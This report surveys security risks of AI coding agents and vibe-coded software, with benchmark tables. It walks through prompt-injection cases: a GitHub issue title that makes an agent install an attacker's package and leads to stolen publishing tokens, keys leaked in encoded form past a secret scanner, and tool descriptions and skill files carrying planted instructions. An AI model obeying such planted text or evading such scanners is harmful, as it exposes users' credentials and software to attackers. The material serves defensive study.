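| Stage | Example with the office assistant | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | It reads an attacker's email | Criminals have put injections on web pages and advertise tools for sending them by email |
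| Privilege escalation | Planted text gets it past its safety rules | Researchers have done this with real products |
| Persistence | It saves the attacker's rule in memory | Researchers have done this with real products |
| Lateral movement | It passes the attack to a colleague's assistant | Self-copying attacks have spread only in laboratories |
| Actions on the objective | It sends out the supplier list | Researchers have extracted data from real products, but no victim has confirmed a loss |

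An attacker doesn't need all five. EchoLeak got data out without using long-term memory or a second assistant. A full worm is therefore much further from becoming an everyday crime than a single theft by email is.

Persistence may be the next stage to become common outside laboratories, because it is useful to ordinary businesses as well as thieves. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories. Gadgil and colleagues cite a campaign in which users installed malicious add-ons that altered agents' memory files, so the attackers didn't need an agent to read a malicious email.

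## How do coding agents and their add-ons let attackers into software?

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software for programmers. An attacker who takes control of one may be able to change the software it works on, and so reach people who use that software but have never used the agent.

### Strangers' text, keys and commands

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers work together. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an *issue* (a bug report or request) or a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code). A coding agent reads both, along with documentation and other people's packages (bundles of reusable code).

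Projects also use GitHub to automate routine work. A *workflow* is a list of steps that GitHub runs on a temporary computer, the *runner*, after an event such as someone opening an issue. The runner may hold keys to cloud services or the tokens that let a project publish new versions. Microsoft notes that project owners designed these workflows for fixed steps. Once they add an agent, a stranger's text can influence which steps run on a computer that may hold the project's keys.

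An agent in a workflow can start as soon as a stranger opens an issue, whereas the office assistant starts only when an employee asks it something.

Microsoft found attempts to exploit this in public projects that used agents from several vendors. One injection was hidden in an HTML comment. Another looked like a feature request and got a bot to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change. If the project had accepted it, the page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the author was practising on a copy of a well-known project, so the injection was probably preparation for an attack.

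### From an issue title to Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have claimed five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude sorted and answered new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and Claude could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this put Cline's releases at risk. His account, *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan, describes an attack in four steps:

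1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that asks Claude to install a helper program. The workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the program. Packages can contain a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code runs before Claude has a chance to inspect it.
3. This workflow can't change Cline's code or read its publishing tokens. But it shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that publishes a test version every night. The attacker's code fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then saves altered ones under the same names.
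4. That night, the publishing workflow loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs where the publishing tokens are, and can steal them.

The tokens for the test versions could publish ordinary releases too. Only the first two steps depend on the model, and the rest use already known weaknesses. Cline had limited what the issue workflow could do on GitHub, but an attacker could get around those limits through the shared cache.

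Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code in every attempt. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against the same model succeeded only 4.7% of the time. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, but his attack probably succeeded more often partly because installing a helper looks like a normal step in a programmer's work. Rahman and Kim's most effective wordings also presented the harmful act as a routine technical task.

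### From one token to 4,000 downloads

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without a reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Saoud Rizwan of Cline explains in *Post-mortem* (2026) that the team removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

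The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have working Cline credentials. He passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. But one still worked, and on 17 February somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours.

The new version added only a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate personal AI agent. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which takes its title from another company's blog, may overstate the number of machines, because one developer can download a package several times and automated systems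 download packages too.

The harm was small. Rizwan reports that nobody took user data and that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs also rated the impact as low, because the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Rizwan also writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk. That seems too generous, because an agent the developer never asked for gives attackers another target if anyone starts it. An attacker could also have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

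It's less certain that the thief got the token through prompt injection. Rizwan attributes the theft to the issue workflow, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how it happened. Khan found failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like cache tampering, though he couldn't tell how the intruder got in. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker, who found Khan's test material before he published his findings, used it against the issue workflow.

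This evidence makes injection the most likely route, and the unauthorised release is certain. Cline's is therefore the real-world case that comes closest to confirmed damage from an indirect prompt injection.

Attackers can also target the people who use coding agents. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories (project folders) after hackers planted malware. According to one group of researchers, the malware stole credentials when someone opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The number of repositories shut down doesn't show how many people lost credentials.

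### One method against three vendors

In April 2026, Aonan Guan published a prompt injection attack that worked against agents from three vendors. He called it Comment and Control, a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped him. The details below come mostly from Guan's own account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

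In each case, the attacker puts instructions in text on GitHub, and the agent runs commands that find the project's keys. The attacker then receives the keys through GitHub, so he doesn't need his own server.

| Agent | Where the attacker writes | How the keys get out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The agent posts them as a "security finding" |
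| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and comments on it | The agent posts the key in a public comment |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden HTML comment in an issue | The agent saves them in a file and includes it in a pull request |

The Copilot attack required the victim to assign the issue to the agent, but the victim saw only a harmless request. It also had to get past three extra defences. GitHub removed the keys from the settings available to Copilot's commands, but other programs on the same machine still had them, and Copilot's commands could read those programs' settings. A scanner looked for keys in outgoing code, but it didn't recognise them in encoded form. A firewall blocked most websites, but it had to let Copilot reach GitHub.

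Not every project that used one of these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, although some projects override this. Guan showed that the attacks were possible and did not report any victims.

### Repairs that leave the next route open

Anthropic responded by blocking `ps`, the command that Guan used to list running programs and their settings. Google added more warnings to the agent's prompt. Guan objected that the agents kept nearly all their other tools and that another command could read the same information.

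Microsoft found a similar gap in a related product, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in an isolated environment without the keys, but the tool for reading files ran outside that environment and could open a system file containing Anthropic's access key. Microsoft's injection presented reading the file as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key before printing it, so that neither Claude nor GitHub's scanner would recognise it as a secret. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, two weeks after Guan's publication, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

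In August, Novee Security presented attacks on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own projects at the Black Hat conference. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that an account with no special rights could run code on the runners for Anthropic's and Google's agent projects by opening one issue. In OpenAI's project, the same technique could take over the agent's next scheduled run. All three vendors released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, but other organisations with similar settings may still be at risk.

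These companies know the problem as well as anyone, so a small team that copies a sample workflow is unlikely to do better. Rizwan writes that letting a model run commands while it processes untrusted input in a workflow is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Bounties without CVEs

Security teams use CVEs, which are public records of individual vulnerabilities, to find out which of their programs need an update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the vendors paid for Guan's findings but issued no CVEs or public advisories. (Microsoft owns GitHub.) People with older versions might therefore not know they were at risk.

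| Vendor | Bounty | Response to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report |
| GitHub | $500 | First called it a known issue without significant risk, then an architectural limitation |

The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan gives the amount. He also reports that Anthropic added security advice to its documentation, so the company wasn't completely silent. GitHub closed his report because it couldn't reproduce the attack, then reopened it after he showed that the product's code was meant to prevent this kind of leak.

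Anthropic's and GitHub's statements both treat the problem as a limit of the design, though neither is specifically about CVEs. This view has some merit, because if every sentence that fooled a model got a CVE, the list would never end, and an update would not fix most of the entries.

The argument is much weaker for these flaws. A product that lets an agent read keys from other running programs has a specific fault, and Anthropic shipped a specific change in response. Vendors have issued CVEs in comparable cases, including EchoLeak and a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that let an attacker run code. Anthropic's response to Novee's findings included CVE-2026-54316.

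Missing records may also be one reason why prompt injection appears so rarely in the incident data behind OWASP's list.

### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

Developers extend coding agents with add-ons such as MCP servers. In 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs showed that these servers' tool descriptions can carry an attack, which they called *tool poisoning*.

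In their example, the tool only adds two numbers, but its description includes an instruction for the model to read a file of private keys and pass the contents along with the numbers. The server receives the keys, but the user sees only a request to add two numbers because the coding program shows a short form of the description and the call.

A poisoned tool description can work even if the agent never uses that tool, because the descriptions of all the tools sit in the same context. One server's text can therefore change how the agent uses another server's tools, for example by redirecting every email the agent sends. A server can also show the user a harmless description at approval and replace that description later.

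This differs from a planted issue or email because the user has chosen to install the tool. An agent needs to take some direction from a tool's description to know how to use the tool. Chu counts seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security by April 2026, after a period of mostly isolated incidents.

### Skill files

A skill file consists almost entirely of instructions for the agent. The agent first loads only the skill's name and a short description, then opens the full file when a task seems to need it. Many users get skills from online marketplaces and never read them.

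Training a model not to obey outside text can't work for skills, because a skill is text the agent is meant to follow. The agent instead has to decide which of the skill's instructions are harmful.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this by adding harmful instructions to 23 skills for work such as editing documents. Pairing these with ordinary user tasks produced 202 test cases, 76 of which contain an instruction that no agent should follow. For example, a skill for Python programming includes a "security procedure" that amounts to ransomware. It encrypts the user's files, sends the passwords to the attacker and deletes the originals.

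The other 126 cases depend on context. In one, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to back up every file to a specific server. The backup is sensible if the company owns the server, but it is theft if an attacker does. The researchers ran these cases with no guidance, with a company policy that allowed the action, and with one that prohibited it.

The table shows how often agents carried out the plainly harmful instructions. For the last column, the researchers tried each instruction at five places in the file and counted a success if any of them worked. The two columns use different sets of instructions, so they are only roughly comparable.

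| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

Bigger models were not consistently safer. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, had the lowest rate, and Sonnet's was more than five times as high.

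In the cases that depend on context, agents without guidance followed the added instruction 41% to 79% of the time. The abstract's figure of "up to 80%" needs careful interpretation because an agent that backs up a file on an installed skill's instructions has not clearly done anything wrong. Schmotz and colleagues themselves call these cases ambiguous.

The results with a prohibition are better evidence of failure. When the policy explicitly prohibited the instruction, three of the models still followed it about 26% of the time on average, down from about 47%. The rate under the prohibition rose to about 44% if the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's short description. The same three models followed the instruction slightly less often when the policy allowed it than when they had no policy.

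Hiding the harmful part in a script that came with the skill made attacks more successful, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% in the context-dependent cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% in the plainly harmful ones. The paper's text gives an average increase of more than 30 percentage points, which doesn't match these figures.

Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to screen skills before installation. The screeners approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the altered ones. But most screeners also rejected skills whose added instruction the company's policy allowed, so a firm that relied on them would block some legitimate skills.

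The models in this test date from 2025, and newer agents may be better at spotting ransomware. But instructions that look routine are still a problem, as Gadgil and colleagues found when newer models installed their vulnerable package.

Attackers can get such files to users. Schmotz and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a researcher put a backdoor in the most downloaded skill on a marketplace for OpenClaw.

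### Packages that do not exist

An attacker can also exploit a model's mistakes without injecting any instructions. Programmers build most software partly from packages, which they install by name from a public registry such as npm. Language models sometimes recommend plausible-sounding packages that don't exist. The registries generally let anyone claim an unused name, so an attacker can ask a model for help with common tasks, note the invented names and publish malware under one of them. Anyone who then follows the same advice installs the malware. Programmers call this *slopsquatting*.

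In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, and at a security conference in 2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended didn't exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

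When the researchers ran the same prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the next name.

Models have changed a great deal since then, so these rates are best treated as historical. An early test suggests that people do install packages that models invent. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called *huggingface-cli*, so he registered an empty one under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. His package was harmless, so this was a demonstration rather than criminal abuse.

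A coding agent can catch many of the package names it invents by looking them up in the registry before installing them. This check fails once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. The agent may also install the package without involving a programmer, who might have questioned an unfamiliar name. As in the attack on Cline's workflow, the package's script can run during installation, before anyone has read the code.

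## How secure is the code that AI writes?

If an agent writes vulnerable code, an attacker can exploit it without a planted instruction or an invented package. In recent tests, coding agents usually produced working programs, but most of these contained the flaw the testers were looking for. The testers chose unusually risky tasks, so these failure rates don't describe AI-written code in general.

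### Two sets of tests

Most software tests check whether a program does what its user wants. The accounts employee's supplier page would pass such tests because its flaw appears only when someone tries to look up another supplier's payments.

Researchers therefore use two suites of tests and hide both from the agent. The functional suite checks that the program works. The security suite carries out an attack on the running program and checks whether it succeeds. Like an agent that refuses all work, a program that does nothing is hard to attack, so the key figure is the share of tasks that pass both:

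joint rate = tasks that pass both suites ÷ all tasks

In one recent test, Claude Fable 5 attempted 450 tasks. Its code worked in 410 of them and passed both suites in 113, for a joint rate of 25.1% (113 ÷ 450). Someone who already has a working program may care more about the share of working code that was secure, which was 27.6% (113 ÷ 410).

### 450 tasks from 150 flaws

Those results come from Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, published in October. They made each task as follows:

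1. They took a program with a known vulnerability and a fix for it.
2. They removed the code around the vulnerability, along with any files or comments that would give away the answer.
3. They described what the missing code had to do without mentioning security.
4. An agent wrote the missing code. It could build and run the program, but it had no internet access and nobody to ask.
5. They ran both suites on the result.

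The original, vulnerable program had to pass the functional suite and fail the security suite, and the repaired program had to pass both. The researchers also pasted the fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which don't affect how a program runs, and rejected any security suite that this version passed. Some tests in the collection they started from could be passed this way because they searched the code for certain words instead of attacking the program.

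Each of the 150 vulnerabilities was the basis for three tasks. The agent had to write the missing functions (a median of 94 lines), whole files (480 lines) or a large part of the program (2,480 lines). The tasks cover seven programming languages.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Secure in all three tasks from one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
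| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by only two tasks, which is too small a difference to mean anything. Kimi K3 produced the most working programs but the fewest secure ones, so a team that chose a model by its functional score would have picked the worst of the six for security. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a secure solution.

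Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max. That model also helped write the tests and task descriptions, but it finished third, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited.

Every model produced fewer working programs as the missing part got larger, but security had no consistent trend. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% for missing functions to 30.7% for the largest tasks, while DeepSeek's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. The paper's text describes the joint rate as flat or rising for every model, which is inconsistent with its figures.

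Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the original design, including its flaw, while an agent writing a larger part can choose its own design. That could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, but not DeepSeek's decline.

### An importer that passed every functional test

In one task, Kimi K3 worked carefully but still left a serious flaw. It had to rebuild the part of a Java program that exports settings as a ZIP archive and imports them again. The archive contains files in YAML, a text format often used for settings. The task description required the agent to parse each file as YAML but did not specify a parsing method.

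Kimi read the description and eleven related files, then wrote 207 lines of code. When the usual build tool failed without internet access, it compiled the program another way. It also wrote its own tests, found that a corrupt archive produced a false report of success, and fixed the problem. The program passed all 33 of Kimi's checks and all 14 hidden functional tests.

The code failed all four security tests. A YAML file can contain a tag that names a type of Java object, and the library's default parser creates whatever object the tag names. Anyone who can upload an archive can therefore make the server create objects they choose. Three of the test attacks created a file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an outside address.

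The library also has a safe parser that rejects these tags. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used it and passed both suites. Qwen and GLM made the same mistake as Kimi, and DeepSeek's code didn't compile.

Kimi's own tests covered ordinary and damaged archives but none that an attacker had prepared, so more tests of the same kind would not have found the flaw.

### Which flaws do agents avoid?

The results vary widely by type of weakness. The table combines all six models.

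| Weakness | Typical mistake | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading or writing outside the memory reserved for some data | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Letting a file name lead outside the permitted folder | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | Letting a visitor's text run as a command | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Creating whatever objects an uploaded file names | 96.8% | 19.0% |
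| Access control | Failing to check whether a user may see or change a record | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Accepting input that the program can't handle safely | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Fetching any address a user supplies, even a private one | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Revealing a password or other private data | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The percentages in the last two rows are rough because those rows cover only seven and eight vulnerabilities. Across all task sizes, the models together produced three secure solutions in 126 attempts for the first of these rows and one in 144 for the second.

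The supplier page's flaw falls under access control. For the specific mistake of letting a user reach someone else's record by changing an identifier, the agents' code worked in 98.4% of attempts, but it both worked and was secure in 19.8%. Even for SQL injection, which has a well-known fix, the code both worked and was secure in only 19.4% of attempts.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the necessary check belongs. Many memory errors can be prevented by a check right beside the code the agent is writing. In one task, an agent had to follow references in an image file, and an attacker could supply a file with none. Five of the six models wrote a loop that handled an empty list of references. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first reference without checking that it existed, so the malicious images crashed the program.

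Preventing information exposure requires knowing where the data will go. In another task, the agents had to define settings, including a key and a password, for syft, a tool that lists a program's software components. All six models copied the style of the neighbouring settings, which syft includes in its reports, so the password appeared in files that users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the key and password appeared in the report and took this as evidence that its code worked. The official fix uses the same code but marks both settings so that syft leaves them out of its reports.

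According to Wu and colleagues, agents currently write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, rather than by thinking about how an attacker might use it. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Solutions were more likely to be secure when the agent had planned for, coded against or tested for the particular risk in the task. Security testing in general, whether or not it addressed that risk, correlated slightly negatively with success. These findings rely on a language model's labels of the agent's behaviour, and a correlation can't prove that better planning caused the better results.

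Some of the failures may also be due to missing information. In a request-forgery task, the agents had to write code that fetches a file from an address a user supplies. All six let the user read any file on the server. The official fix restricts reading to one folder, but the task description didn't mention that restriction. A human programmer might not have known about it either, but could have asked. Still, a programmer who thought about attackers would probably have questioned whether users should be able to read the server's system files.

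### What does 25% mean?

This result does not mean that three-quarters of the code AI writes is insecure, because every task in the benchmark comes from a place where a program already had a security flaw, and most code offers no opportunity for one. The researchers also favoured difficult cases. They ranked the public vulnerabilities by the size of the fix and of the program, then selected the hardest in each language, which gave them 115 of the 150 cases. The other 35 are Java cases that security experts built from flaws in their companies' software, and these were not ranked in the same way.

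Suppose an application has 200 functions and four of them involve a risk like those in the benchmark. If the agent has a 25% chance of writing each of those four securely, it will produce three insecure functions on average, or 1.5% of the total. But if the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four are secure is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a low rate of insecure functions can still leave nearly every application vulnerable.

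The tasks in an ordinary application are probably easier. But even if the agent got each risky function right 90% of the time, there would be a 34% chance of a flaw in at least one of the four.

The benchmark may also understate how well agents would do on a company's own software. Experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a public project's original code from memory, including its flaw. This is less likely with code that a model has never seen. The descriptions also didn't mention security, and most of the retested models did considerably better when given a one-sentence security reminder.

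On the other hand, a program that passes the security suite may still be insecure, because the suite tests for the known flaw and the agent could have introduced another one elsewhere.

### Newer models on an older test

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier benchmark, *SusVibes*, whose 186 Python tasks were built in a similar way, from features that human programmers had first written insecurely. The agents received a general reminder to consider security. The agent that produced working code most often used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked for 57.0% of tasks, and both worked and was secure for 11.8% of all tasks.

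In one task, the agent had to write the password-checking function for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its code worked, but in some cases it returned an answer too soon. An attacker could measure the difference in response time and work out which usernames existed.

Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs newer agents on an extended version of these tasks. It asks the agents to follow good security practice and removes results where an agent looked up or remembered the known fix. The table combines the June copy of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with the September results from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The last column is the fourth divided by the third.

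| Model | Agent software | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
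| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since Endor Labs says its scores are uncertain by two to three percentage points. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) also gives Fable 5.1's joint rate as 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of about one task. But the overall improvement is too large to be due to chance. The best models now produce secure code for about a third of these tasks, and a little over 40% of their working code is secure.

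Haynes notes that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models had nearly the same share of secure code, and suggests that the difficulty may lie in the problem rather than in any one model. Two models are weak evidence for that. Opus 5 had already reached a slightly higher share, so the rate may have levelled off for now, but it could just as well rise with the next generation.

As with attacks on memory, the software around the model affects the results. Endor Labs measured a joint rate of 19.0% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and 29% for the same model in Cursor, a rival coding program.

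The Last Secure Code Benchmark didn't test Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. On Endor Labs' tasks, Fable 5.1's joint rate was nearly double Fable 5's in the same software, so the strongest models of October 2026 could probably score higher than 25.1% on the newer benchmark.

### Different tasks, different percentages

BaxBench tests agents on writing complete programs instead of changing existing ones. The agent gets descriptions of 28 web services, such as one that converts uploaded files to a ZIP archive, and has to build each with 14 programming toolkits, for a total of 392 tasks. The testers then attack the finished services over the network. In the original 2025 study, Vero and colleagues could exploit about half of the working programs. In September 2026, Wang, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked in 57.9% of BaxBench tasks, well below its functional score on the Last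 Secure Code Benchmark. Percentages from different benchmarks therefore aren't interchangeable, even for the same model.

The security company Veracode used much smaller tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. It had more than 100 models complete 80 short pieces of code, each of which gave the models a chance to introduce a known type of flaw. The models introduced the flaw in 45% of cases, and newer or larger models were no better on average.

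Veracode scored the code with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. This method can miss flaws or flag harmless code, and it doesn't check whether the program works. Veracode also sells tools for finding such flaws, so, like Endor Labs, it gains from alarming results. Its result best describes models up to mid-2025. The more recent scores on the SusVibes tasks show that the strongest coding agents have since improved.

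### Is AI code worse than human code?

We can't tell from the benchmarks above whether AI writes less secure code than humans do, because none of them has a human baseline. Every feature in SusVibes is one that a human programmer first implemented insecurely, so those programmers would have a joint rate of 0%. Claude Fable 5.1's 37.4% on Endor Labs' version looks better only because the researchers chose cases where a human had failed. If they had chosen cases where an AI had failed, that AI would score 0% and the humans would look better.

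In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks couldn't fairly compare AI agents with people because they didn't recreate the situations in which people introduce flaws. Their benchmark reconstructs such situations in 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, so an agent faces much the same job as the human did. But the tasks all come from cases where people introduced flaws, so they can't show how often people get such jobs right.

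Early studies with human participants avoided this problem, but the best-known figure from that period comes from a study with no human group. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as programmers typed, write 1,689 programs in situations with a security risk. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant based on an OpenAI model, and the others worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were also more likely to believe that their code was secure.

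Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Lost at C*, from the same year. They asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, where memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

The two experiments used different tasks and languages, which may explain the different results. In both, a person wrote the program with help from an early model, so neither is a good guide to the security of programs that an agent writes and tests entirely by itself.

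*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, compared more than 500,000 samples of finished Python and Java code written by people and by three language models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. This is the strongest of these results against AI code, because the samples didn't come from a list of known human failures. But the researchers used static analysis on separate pieces of code, and the models were older and weaker than the coding agents of 2026.

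These studies suggest that code from older models was often less secure than code written by people. It is still unclear whether this is true of current agents. A fair test would choose tasks without regard to who had failed at them before, give professionals and agents the same task descriptions, and attack both sets of programs in the same way.

Even if agents' code had no more flaws per line than human programmers' code, an organisation that used agents could end up with more flaws, because agents make it easy to write more software. Each new program also gives attackers another place to look. Professional teams often have a second person read the code before it goes online, and vibe coding removes that safeguard.

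## What goes wrong in applications built by vibe coding?

In the benchmark tests, an agent wrote one part of a program and the researchers already knew which flaw to look for. In vibe coding, the agent writes the whole application, and often nobody checks it for flaws before strangers start using it.

### Who reads the code?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* in early 2025. As *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes it, the programmer states what she wants in ordinary language, an AI assistant writes the code, and she mostly doesn't read it line by line. If something breaks, she gives the assistant the error message instead of tracing the fault herself.

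A programmer who accepts an AI's suggestions still decides how the program fits together, asks for a function, reads it, and keeps or rejects it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes AI-assisted programming, where the developer remains responsible for the design, implementation and review, from vibe coding, where the AI takes over most of the decisions. The accounts employee, for example, never decided who should be able to read the data on her supplier page. She didn't know there was a decision to make, and the agent made it for her by writing the page without an access check.

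Vibe coders also let AI write the files that control how a program is packaged and put online. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a debugging file that contained about 512,000 lines of the product's source code. Xie traces the leak to a faulty packaging rule and treats it as a failure of vibe coding, because the tool's lead developer had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions. That inference is weak, because the developer's statement covers only his own code and doesn't mean that nobody reviewed it. Programmers were also forgetting to exclude files from packages long before AI assistants existed.

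### 200 live applications

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a website that builds applications for people without technical training. Claude Code leaves a settings folder in a project, and Lovable puts its name in the page's metadata. The search returned 74,800 projects. The researchers dropped tutorials, poorly documented projects, and very small or very large ones, which left 38,078.

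They then applied a strict test of vibe coding. AI had to have written a project's first commit (a saved set of changes), at least 90% of all its commits and at least 90% of its lines. The 9,041 applications that passed had a median of 8,254 lines of code, and the median time from first commit to last was just over eight days. About 96% were web applications. Of those, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers picked 200 at random to audit:

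1. Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each examined every application twice, with different security instructions each time. This produced 11,150 raw findings.
2. The researchers merged duplicates and removed flaws that AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.
3. Another agent checked whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code, and tried a harmless test on the live site. This left 1,287.
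4. Two of the authors reviewed each remaining candidate independently. They kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these flaws, and the average was about six per application. The reviewers rated 65.77% of the flaws high or critical. One healthcare provider's platform had a flaw that exposed a large amount of customer information and another that gave an attacker full control of the server.

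The five most common categories were:

| Category | Typical mistake | Flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | Failing to check whether a user may see or change a record | 339 (28.6%) | 64.0% |
| Injection | Letting a visitor's text run as code | 199 (16.8%) | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | Missing or ineffective login checks | 176 (14.8%) | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | Storing secrets without real encryption | 112 (9.4%) | 36.5% |
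| Security misconfiguration | Leaving unsafe settings in place | 108 (9.1%) | 36.5% |

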